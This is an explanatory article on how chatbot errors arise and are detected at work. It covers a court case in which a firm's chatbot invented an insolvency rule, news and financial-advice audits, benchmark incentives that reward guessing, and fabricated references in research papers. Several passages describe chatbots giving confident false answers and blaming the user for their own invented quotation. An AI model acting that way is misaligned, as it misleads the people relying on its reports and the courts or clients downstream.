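# Errors in chatbot output used for work, and how people detect them

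## What chatbots do and the ways their answers can be wrong

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, is a conversational program that runs on a large language model (LLM). Developers train the model on text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer requests. People use chatbots at work to look things up and to draft reports, court filings, papers and advice, and some of the output is false. In March 2026 a junior solicitor at the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the firm's chatbot for the exact words of an insolvency rule, and it returned a paragraph that appears nowhere in the rules. Two senior colleagues approved a letter that presented the paragraph to the High Court as law. The judge looked up the rule and found that it dealt with something else (Mullen, 2026, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*).

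"Hallucination" is the common name for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it makes software sound like a mind, but judges and researchers still use it.

### How a chatbot composes an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Current chatbots often generate pages of reasoning before the answer, and many can use a search engine or a calculator, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

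Training leaves the model with a very large set of numbers, adjusted until its predictions fit the training text, rather than a collection of documents it can consult. The model may reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs thousands of times in the training text. When asked for a rarely discussed sub-paragraph of a procedural rule, it may produce wording that resembles such a rule but isn't the actual text.

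This is why fluency is such poor evidence. The paragraph that the solicitor received began "The court may, in an order made under this rule", and went on to two lettered limbs, just as a real rule might. Mullen remarked on how closely it followed the style of an insolvency rule. In human writing, style and knowledge tend to go together, since someone who can draft a convincing rule has usually read a lot of rules and knows where to find this one. An LLM can produce the style without the content. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, make the same point about answers in general: correct and hallucinated ones can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. (Why a model produces a guess where it could leave a blank has to do with how developers train and score it.)

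In retrieval, software turns the user's question into a search of the web or a firm's own files and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Those passages strongly influence the words the model generates in its answer.

The Pinsent Masons transcripts show how a chatbot's answers changed once it was given the source text. The court had asked what power it had to release a liquidator from liability when the liquidator's cases passed to someone else. In March, without any source text, the chatbot cited wording in rule 12.37(5) as the source of that power. On the afternoon of 14 April, after the court objected that no such words existed, the chatbot attributed them to rule 12.37(8), which is about a schedule of information. The solicitor then pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, and the chatbot correctly replied that the wording was nowhere in the rule and that the firm should admit it.

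Answers based on retrieval can still be wrong in several ways. The search can return an old page, the wrong page, or nothing, which is what happened when the solicitor had the chatbot search for the rule in March. The model can misreport a good page. It can also write something false later in a conversation that contains a correct source. The chatbot had the true text of the rule in the conversation when the solicitor asked it to draft an explanation of the first letter, but the explanation it wrote was untrue, according to Mullen's evidence.

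### Kinds of error

For most kinds of error, the examples come from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025). Evaluators from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search) gave to news questions. The answers date from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced those models, so the examples illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it does today.

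The simplest kind of error is an invented fact. When someone asked ChatGPT whether to worry about bird flu, it said that "regions like Shropshire and parts of Dorset" were setting up prevention zones where farmers had to keep poultry indoors. In fact, all of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. Readers can't detect the error from the sentence alone, so they have to know the facts already or look them up.

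A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, case or report that does not exist. ChatGPT linked one user to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040, but neither the article nor an official EU policy of that name existed. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, admitted in July 2026 that it had put AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Fabricated references are among the easier errors to detect, because a search for the title or case number finds nothing. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot produced them, because people miscited cases long before chatbots existed. Rose's article mainly concerns a second non-existent case, *R v J*, cited in a prosecutor's written decision. The prosecutor told the court that the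 citation was a mistake for a real case from 2009, and the judges did not explain how it had got there.

An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not contain what the answer attributes to it. ChatGPT wrote that a named reporter at the Finnish broadcaster Yle had described how Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, weakened the independence of the judiciary. The reporter had written about Orbán, but the article had nothing about the judiciary. Anyone who clicked the link had to read the article to catch the error, and might well have stopped after seeing the right author and subject.

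Detecting an altered quotation requires comparing it word by word with the original. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as saying "stupid trade war", when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." The Canadian evaluator thought the misquotation probably came from several news outlets that had reported him denouncing a stupid trade war, so checking it against second-hand reports could have seemed to confirm it. Chatbots also make up whole quotations. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed one quotation to the union and another to the city council, but neither was in the sources it cited.

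Chatbots sometimes present outdated facts as current. Copilot put NATO's membership at 30, leaving out Sweden, which had joined in 2024. It accurately reported the 2023 news story it cited, so only a newer source would reveal the error. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, even though the article it cited reported his death and named his successor, Leo XIV.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because every statement in the answer can be true. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source it cited includes both numbers, but also shows that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge. Climate change had therefore intensified 25 of the 29 events that could be judged, or 86%, while the answer implied 11%. A reader who searched the source for "219" and "25" would have found both numbers and thought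 the answer was correct.

Readers can sometimes detect faulty inferences and calculations from the answer alone. Perplexity reported that the website of Georgia's public broadcaster had no information about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. The lack of information doesn't support that conclusion. Readers can also check arithmetic if the answer includes the numbers used. If a hypothetical answer says that sales rose from 40 million to 50 million and calls that 20% growth, a reader can calculate that the correct figure is 25%.

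Finally, a chatbot can describe a file that the model never read. If an upload fails or the software cuts off part of a long document, the chatbot may still produce a confident summary based on the title and the conversation. The Pinsent Masons solicitor had a similar problem when asking what section 173 of the Insolvency Act says. The chatbot gave a detailed, paragraph-by-paragraph description of the section as governing compulsory liquidation. Section 173 actually governs voluntary liquidation, and Mullen found that the reply only vaguely resembled the real text.

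Chatbots can also be wrong about what was said in the conversation itself. When the solicitor asked where the false quotation had come from, the chatbot attributed it to the solicitor's own message. The solicitor had mentioned the supposed power when asking for a draft, but the chatbot had produced the wording ten days before.

A reader who has only the text can detect bad logic, bad sums, contradictions and claims with no source, but little else. Prior knowledge helps a great deal. Mullen had consulted that chapter of the rules from time to time, so it was a surprise to learn of a clear power in it that the judge had never noticed, and this prompted the search.

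### The path of an error

An error begins when a model generates it. The user may notice something odd and may check the statement, then either removes it or keeps it. A statement that stays in the draft goes on to someone else, perhaps a colleague, a client or a court, who faces the same choices with less information about where it came from. An error that remains in the document after all the checks is called a surviving error.

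Several readers at Pinsent Masons failed to notice that the rule was false. The junior solicitor emailed it to a senior associate, who had once searched the Act for such a power and found none. The associate assumed that the junior had found something new. Ten days later the partner in charge read the draft letter, assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that the letter looked "good to go". The associate then reviewed it only briefly, reasoning that the partner had already checked it. The firm sent it within the hour.

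When the chatbot first supplied the quotation, its answer included a warning to verify the wording on the government's legislation website before relying on it. The email and the letter included the quotation but not the warning. Neither of the senior lawyers knew that a chatbot had been involved.

The error then reached a reader who could recognise it and had a reason to look, which was partly luck. Judges deal with applications of this type among their daily electronic paperwork, with no time set aside, and one who knew the chapter less well might have accepted the letter. The damage an error does also depends on when it is caught. In the July extradition appeal, the invented cases were found before the hearing, and Rose reports that they had no effect on the judgment. *R v J* was already in the record of a decision to continue a prosecution, so the High Court had to deal with it in a challenge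 to that decision. The judges called it unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference to the outcome.

Errors that nobody catches go unrecorded, so the known cases come disproportionately from places like courts, where an opponent or a judge has reason to check claims.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed experiments on people using AI advice, divide what a user does with a wrong answer into three steps that studies often fail to distinguish. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it against something other than the answer itself, and a person can attempt this and still miss the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect one's decision or document.

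Readers may doubt a chatbot's answer because something in it is implausible or clashes with what they know. They may also distrust a whole category of content. For example, someone who has learned that chatbots get citations and figures wrong may check every citation, including the ones that look fine.

Each step can happen without the next. The junior solicitor seems to have had doubts. Shortly before the letter went out, the solicitor asked the chatbot again for the exact words of the rule, then where the quotation came from, then whether to change the wording. The replies repeatedly included advice to use the legislation website, and one included a note that checking would take a few minutes. As far as the record shows, the solicitor never looked. Mullen had no statement from the solicitor and made no final findings, but called this the kindest reading, because the alternative was that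 the solicitor had seen the real rule and sent the letter anyway. Asking the same chatbot again was not useful verification, because it returned the same false text.

The senior associate checked part of the second letter, which explained the first, but missed an error. This time the associate looked up the provisions that the letter mentioned, and the letter had them right. The associate did not check the letter's claim that the false quotation had been a summary of those provisions, and that claim was wrong.

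People can find an error without acting on it. After the solicitor pasted in the actual text of the rule, the chatbot's reply made it clear that the quoted words did not exist. The solicitor still kept asking for drafts that would explain why the firm had referred to the rule, and the firm eventually conceded that the words were missing but denied that it had meant them as a quotation. People can also reject an answer on a hunch, without having identified any mistake in it.

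Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring one that is right. The same person can do both. In a single set of chats, the solicitor accepted the false rule and ignored the correct advice to verify it. So a measure that only makes people trust chatbots less could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough independent checking. Overreliance describes what happens when that advice is wrong. A person with automation bias will look competent as long as the advice is good. According to the Solicitor News article *Pinsent Masons criticised after AI-generated inaccuracies in letters misled the court*, Mullen thought the junior solicitor had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" to the program. The term fits the two senior lawyers less well, because they believed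 they were reading a colleague's research and would not have seen a warning on the chatbot's screen.

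## Why models guess, and how often answers are wrong

When the Pinsent Masons solicitor asked for the wording of an insolvency rule, the chatbot wrote a paragraph of law instead of replying that it didn't have the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for such guesses. Training text contains little information about rare facts, and the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for answering "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

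"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama (Meta's model) each gave a different plausible title, and none had the right title or year.

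### Rare facts

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses only text. It produces a "base model" that imitates that text, so the model should generate each kind of statement about as often as people write it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a good base model will generate some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true.

Their proof links writing true statements to the easier job of recognising them. In the proof, a program has to sort statements, half of them true and half random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. If the model sorts badly, it must be giving some false statements the probability that true ones should have, so it will sometimes generate them. The rate of false output is at least about twice the sorting error rate, minus some correction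 terms.

A model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern and a person's name doesn't reveal the date. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in their training text.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model will lack by using an idea of Alan Turing's. Turing showed that the share of items that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that imitates those sources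 will still write dates for these people, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

With a hundred million training examples, the exact theorem subtracts about two percentage points from the 20% to correct for sample size and the number of possible wrong dates. It also subtracts any miscalibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text, just as it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be useless at predicting text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and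 Vempala, 2023) takes its title from this link between calibration and error. It made an earlier version of the argument that left out users' questions and "I don't know" answers.

The theorem covers only base models, and the 2025 paper rejects the common claim that hallucination is inevitable in any system. Its counterexample is a program that answers some questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to all others.

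Models make errors on more than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because it receives text as multi-letter tokens. The company's reasoning model, R1, got the right count by spelling the word out first. More reasoning can fix errors like this, but it can't supply a fact the model was never given, such as someone's birthday. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, would take more computation than is feasible to answer.

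### Why guessing survives further training

Developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" in the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most tests of language models work like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, on which a student should fill in every blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some made-up details.

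Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 4 right, so it has 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the second model higher, 64 to 60.

The authors' remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

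p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Cancelling −pt from both sides leaves p > t, so with this penalty it is worth answering exactly when confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score whenever confidence was above two-thirds.) With no penalty, the expected score for a guess is p, the probability that it is right, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more than a blank.

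| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under the 3-point penalty, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser scores 64 − 108 = −44.

Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want them added to the main benchmarks, since a developer can ignore a separate hallucination test and still rank first on the leaderboards. They want the threshold stated because otherwise the model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution suits every grader.

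### Objections and later evidence

The second half of the argument is about incentives. The paper shows that a test-taker who wants the highest score should guess, but it doesn't compare a model trained with penalties for wrong answers to one trained without them. How much of the guessing in actual chatbots comes from benchmark scores is still an open question.

Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but adds that this kind of training can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, new scoring rules on leaderboards would solve only part of the problem.

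A threshold is also useful only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues note that later training can disturb this. They also cite research that found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is right, which suggests that training could use those signals.

Kalai and colleagues concede that their theory suits single factual questions better than long documents. It treats a biography with one false date and a biography with ten as the same error. It also does not account for hedged answers, such as giving a season when the exact date is uncertain. Retrieval reduces errors but does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than no answer when the search finds nothing.

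A chatbot that often declines to answer is less useful. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. False answers became more common, which NewsGuard attributed to the chatbots declining fewer questions.

Since then, at least one prominent tester has adopted penalties. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently of their developers, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Its index deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, so a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. This is the Kalai rule with t = 0.5. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a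 correct one.

Developers have since shown that they can reduce guessing without making models less knowledgeable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis tested finished products, so its results don't show what OpenAI changed in training or whether penalties contributed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) describes a more direct method, which trains models to reason about their own uncertainty.

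### Reading a "hallucination rate"

GPT-6.2 Astra guesses a little more than the Astra model it succeeded. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, the firm had published rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

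The first figure means that Astra gave a wrong answer, when it could have declined, on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. It is not the share of all Astra's answers that are false, because it leaves out the right ones. Subtracting the accuracy percentage from 100 and multiplying the result by the rate gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. If Astra answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 40 remain, and 59% of 40 is about 24 wrong answers.

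The next table assumes an accuracy of 60% for all four models. This is only for illustration, since their real accuracies differ.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Declined per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 7% |
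| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 3% |

The last column probably matters most to someone deciding whether to check an answer. Even if both models knew the same amount, Astra's answers on this test would be wrong about ten times as often as Argon's. But the result depends on the assumed accuracy. At 67%, the highest on the firm's list in September, Astra would give 19 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 24.

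A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines most of the rest. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the September list, 1%. If such a model answered 10 questions in 100 correctly, it would get about one wrong and decline the other 89. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index score of 43. If the index is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, as Artificial Analysis' description suggests, Fable 5.1 gave about 24 wrong answers per 100, which would be a hallucination rate of roughly 73%.

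So a buyer needs both numbers. The test questions are also deliberately hard, so a model that fails on a third of them may fail far less often on the questions people ask at work.

### The broadcasters' study

Field audits use questions closer to ordinary ones, and people grade the answers. The largest such study on news is by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, and most of the earlier examples of errors come from it. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the 22 broadcasters, from 18 countries, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four chatbots in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

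Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Significant issues affected sourcing in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. These percentages are based on 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The total of more than 3,000 also includes answers to extra questions that individual broadcasters chose.

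The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing issues, so it is not the share of answers that were false. A sourcing issue could be a claim that the cited page did not support, but it could also be the lack of any source, and an answer with no source may be entirely true. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), blurs this distinction by applying the 45% to misrepresentation. The 20% for accuracy, which includes misquotation, is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer.

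Gemini also raised the overall figure. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three chatbots combined. The four hardly differed on accuracy alone, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

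An earlier, smaller BBC study found significant issues in 51% of answers from December 2024. That figure isn't directly comparable with the new study's 45%, which covers many countries and languages. In the BBC's own part of the new study, the rate was 37%. This drop is too large to be a sampling accident, and it came even though the first round had used paid or business versions of three of the chatbots. However, the newer questions included fewer developing stories, which may have made them easier. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this change could easily be chance because the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers.

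ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but people still cite the figures. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% and 31% when reporting the EBU's current demands on AI companies.

### The financial questions

*Artificial Authority*, a more recent audit published by Saturn in September 2026, tested newer models against a much harsher standard. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots fall short. Its staff asked 18 models 121 questions on pensions, tax, debt and savings. They asked each question five times, because the same model can answer differently on different runs, and collected more than 10,000 answers.

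Saturn found that the models failed 57% of the time on average. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the fullest description of the grading. To pass, an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so an otherwise correct answer that omitted one deadline failed. Under this standard, a model that includes each of ten required items 92% of the time would pass only 43% of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's study.

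Most of the failures that Randall describes were omissions. Missing figures, limits or deadlines accounted for 18.4% of failures, other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%, invented rules for 6.1%, and out-of-date rules for 2.3%. If Saturn put each failed answer in one category, about 32 of every 100 answers failed because something was missing, and between 3 and 4 failed because of an invented rule. Another 20 or so failed for other reasons, which may include plain factual mistakes, so the true rate of false answers could be well above 4%. But it is still well below 57%, which headlines such as Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) don't convey.

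An omission can still be serious. Someone who follows good pension advice but never hears about the deadline may lose money.

The comparisons within the study are more informative than the average, because Saturn applied the same standard to every model. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, the average failure rate was 88%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. Even on the easiest questions, which required no calculation, nearly half of the answers failed, though that may reflect the strict standard as much as any lack of knowledge.

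### Why the figures can't be compared

It makes little sense to rank the 59%, the 45% and the 57%, because they count different things.

| Test | Systems | What counts against the model | Out of what | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | A wrong answer where it could have declined | Questions not answered correctly | 59% |
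| EBU, answers from May–June 2025 | Four free chatbots | A significant issue, including missing or unsuitable sources | All rated answers to 30 news questions | 45% |
| Randall on Saturn, September 2026 | 17 current models, free and paid (the average leaves out one retired model) | Any missing or wrong required item | All answers to 121 financial questions | 57% |

The grading standard alone can change a score by ten percentage points or more. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a summary by a company in the field, lists a test on which the leading model scored about 61% with partial credit and 51% when every item had to be right. GDP.pdf, a test of professional document work, gives credit only when a response meets every criterion. The best score in September 2026 was 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. Because a single missed criterion is enough to fail, this score does not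 mean that two-thirds of what the model writes about a document is false.

Other audits of financial advice report milder findings, partly because they use different criteria. The British consumer organisation Which? gave up to 20 points for each of five qualities, including relevance and clarity, and found the chatbots generally good at summarising information from the web. A study described by MIT Sloan had 1,000 adults write their own prompts and compared the advice with an economic model of lifetime saving. The chatbots gave sensible advice on saving and diversification but handled shocks such as unemployment less well. An answer could do well in that study but fail Saturn's test for omitting a tax limit.

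Few of these figures come with a human baseline. The EBU acknowledges that news organisations make the same types of error, though they have procedures for correcting them. Its study did not include answers by journalists for other journalists to grade under the same rules. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear whether a worker who uses a chatbot will produce more errors than one who searches the web in a hurry. A baseline can also be humbling for the professionals. AllMind describes a test of investment research in which professional reports scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and the best AI system 2.31. The professionals won, but they were a long way from full marks. (Automated judges did most of the scoring, so the comparison is rough.)

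Even a perfect audit wouldn't give a particular worker's error rate, because the rate depends partly on what the worker asks. A solicitor who asks for sub-paragraph (5) of an insolvency rule is far more likely to get a wrong answer than one who asks the same chatbot about the leading case on negligence, for the reasons that Kalai and colleagues give. The rate also depends on the model version and on whether the worker pastes in the source. Answers with citations can fail in other ways, and a long report has many more places for errors than a single answer does.

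Answers can also be wrong because the worker's question contains a mistake. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that Which? tested ChatGPT by asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice based on the wrong figure. Tests that use only questions without mistakes won't detect this weakness.

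To get the most relevant error rate, a team can grade a chatbot's answers to a random sample of the team's own past questions, using the standard its work requires. But small samples can mislead. If the team checks 30 answers and finds no errors, the true rate could still be almost 10%, because a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten will answer 30 questions correctly about 4% of the time.

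## False references in research papers

A reference is the easiest part of a chatbot's output to check, because the cited work either exists or it doesn't. The checker doesn't have to judge whether an omission was serious or a source suitable, as the graders of news and financial answers did. Researchers also write references in a fairly standard format, and free databases cover most of the works they cite, so a program can check millions of them. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem audit only the references in computer science papers, because judging a technical claim often takes an expert.

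Research papers are the best place to measure how many chatbot errors get published. Counting false references measures only one kind of error, though, because a paper can list every work it cites correctly and still misreport what they all say.

### Invented and corrupted references

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Its staff confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 references by what was wrong with them.

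Of the 100 false references, 66 were entirely made up. One listed an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real journal that never published it. Another 27 mixed true and false details. One of these cited a real paper on how well language models reason, but left out two of its authors, added someone else and gave the wrong conference and year. Four more had working links that led to a different paper, so a reader who clicked might have accepted the reference without noticing the mismatch. Two contained placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and the last had a plausible title that matched no real work.

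Ansari coded all 100 references alone. The method largely explains a finding Ansari emphasizes, that every reference combined several kinds of failure. Ansari gave each reference both a main and a secondary category, and a paper that doesn't exist will nearly always have a made-up title as well as made-up authors.

Sometimes a researcher already knows which paper to cite and needs a chatbot only for the details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for entries in BibTeX, a format that many scientists use to store references. All three models could search the web, and newer ones have since replaced them. They got 83.6% of individual fields (such as the year or page numbers) right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely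 correct.

Each entry had about eight scored fields. If errors fell at random, about 24% of entries (0.836⁸) would be fully correct. The actual share was twice that, so the errors must cluster in certain entries. Rao and Callison-Burch found that some entries had the wrong author, title and venue, as if the model had described a different work, while others had only one wrong field.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones, although the models could search for both. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on what they had memorised. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts. When the models revised their entries against records from a lookup tool, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

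### False alarms

A program that can't find a reference hasn't shown that it is false. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and reported that 17% were "phantoms". But 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs. Only 48 references, under 1% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. The paper now has a different title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

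*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references. After checking by hand, the researchers could confirm only 30 as fabricated. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but all the wrong authors, so an audit that looked only at titles would have missed it.

Different methods can also give very different results for the same conference. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two false references, while GPTZero found at least one in only about 1% of papers. This is probably partly because GPTZero's staff confirmed each case, whereas Russinovich and colleagues count "likely" false references that their software couldn't resolve even with a web search.

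### The audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of false alarms by estimating the total number of false references, without trying to determine whether any particular reference is false.

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). The first three hold preprints, which authors usually post before peer review. They took a random 10% of journal papers from PubMed Central.

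Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. References without a title, 18.2% of the data, were excluded. A title counted as a match if it was within three single-character edits of one in the index, with looser rules for long titles and missing subtitles. This step matched 95.1% of references.

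Many of the remaining 4.9% pointed to news stories, reports or software, and in others the program had picked out the wrong words as the title. After GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed the non-academic items and extracted the titles again, a repeat search left 1.54%.

The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, or if the same title appeared in at least three other records. Zhao and colleagues required three because a single citation can be enough for Google Scholar to list a fabricated work. The rule accepts real works that the databases lack, but also fabricated references that enough authors have copied.

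References that failed every step were "unmatched", but many of them are real. A small, steady share was already unmatched before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because of formatting problems and works that the main databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as their method's ordinary error rate and count only the excess as hallucinated. They calculate the excess with a regression that compares each month with November 2022 and adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences people cite.

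Suppose an archive receives a million references a month. Before ChatGPT, 3,000 of them were unmatched, and now 7,000 are. The excess of 4,000 is the estimated number of fabricated references, but the calculation can't tell which 4,000 of the 7,000 they are. If u is the old unmatched rate and ε the excess, the chance that any one unmatched reference is fabricated is

p = ε/(ε + u) = 0.4%/(0.4% + 0.3%) ≈ 57%.

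That is good enough for estimating a total but far too weak for accusing an author.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that ordinary errors stayed at their 2022 rate. To check the estimate, eight students searched the web by hand, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives. In every archive, the share they judged non-existent matched the predicted share to within sampling error. That error can be about ten percentage points either way, so the check is rough, but it would have revealed a large mistake.

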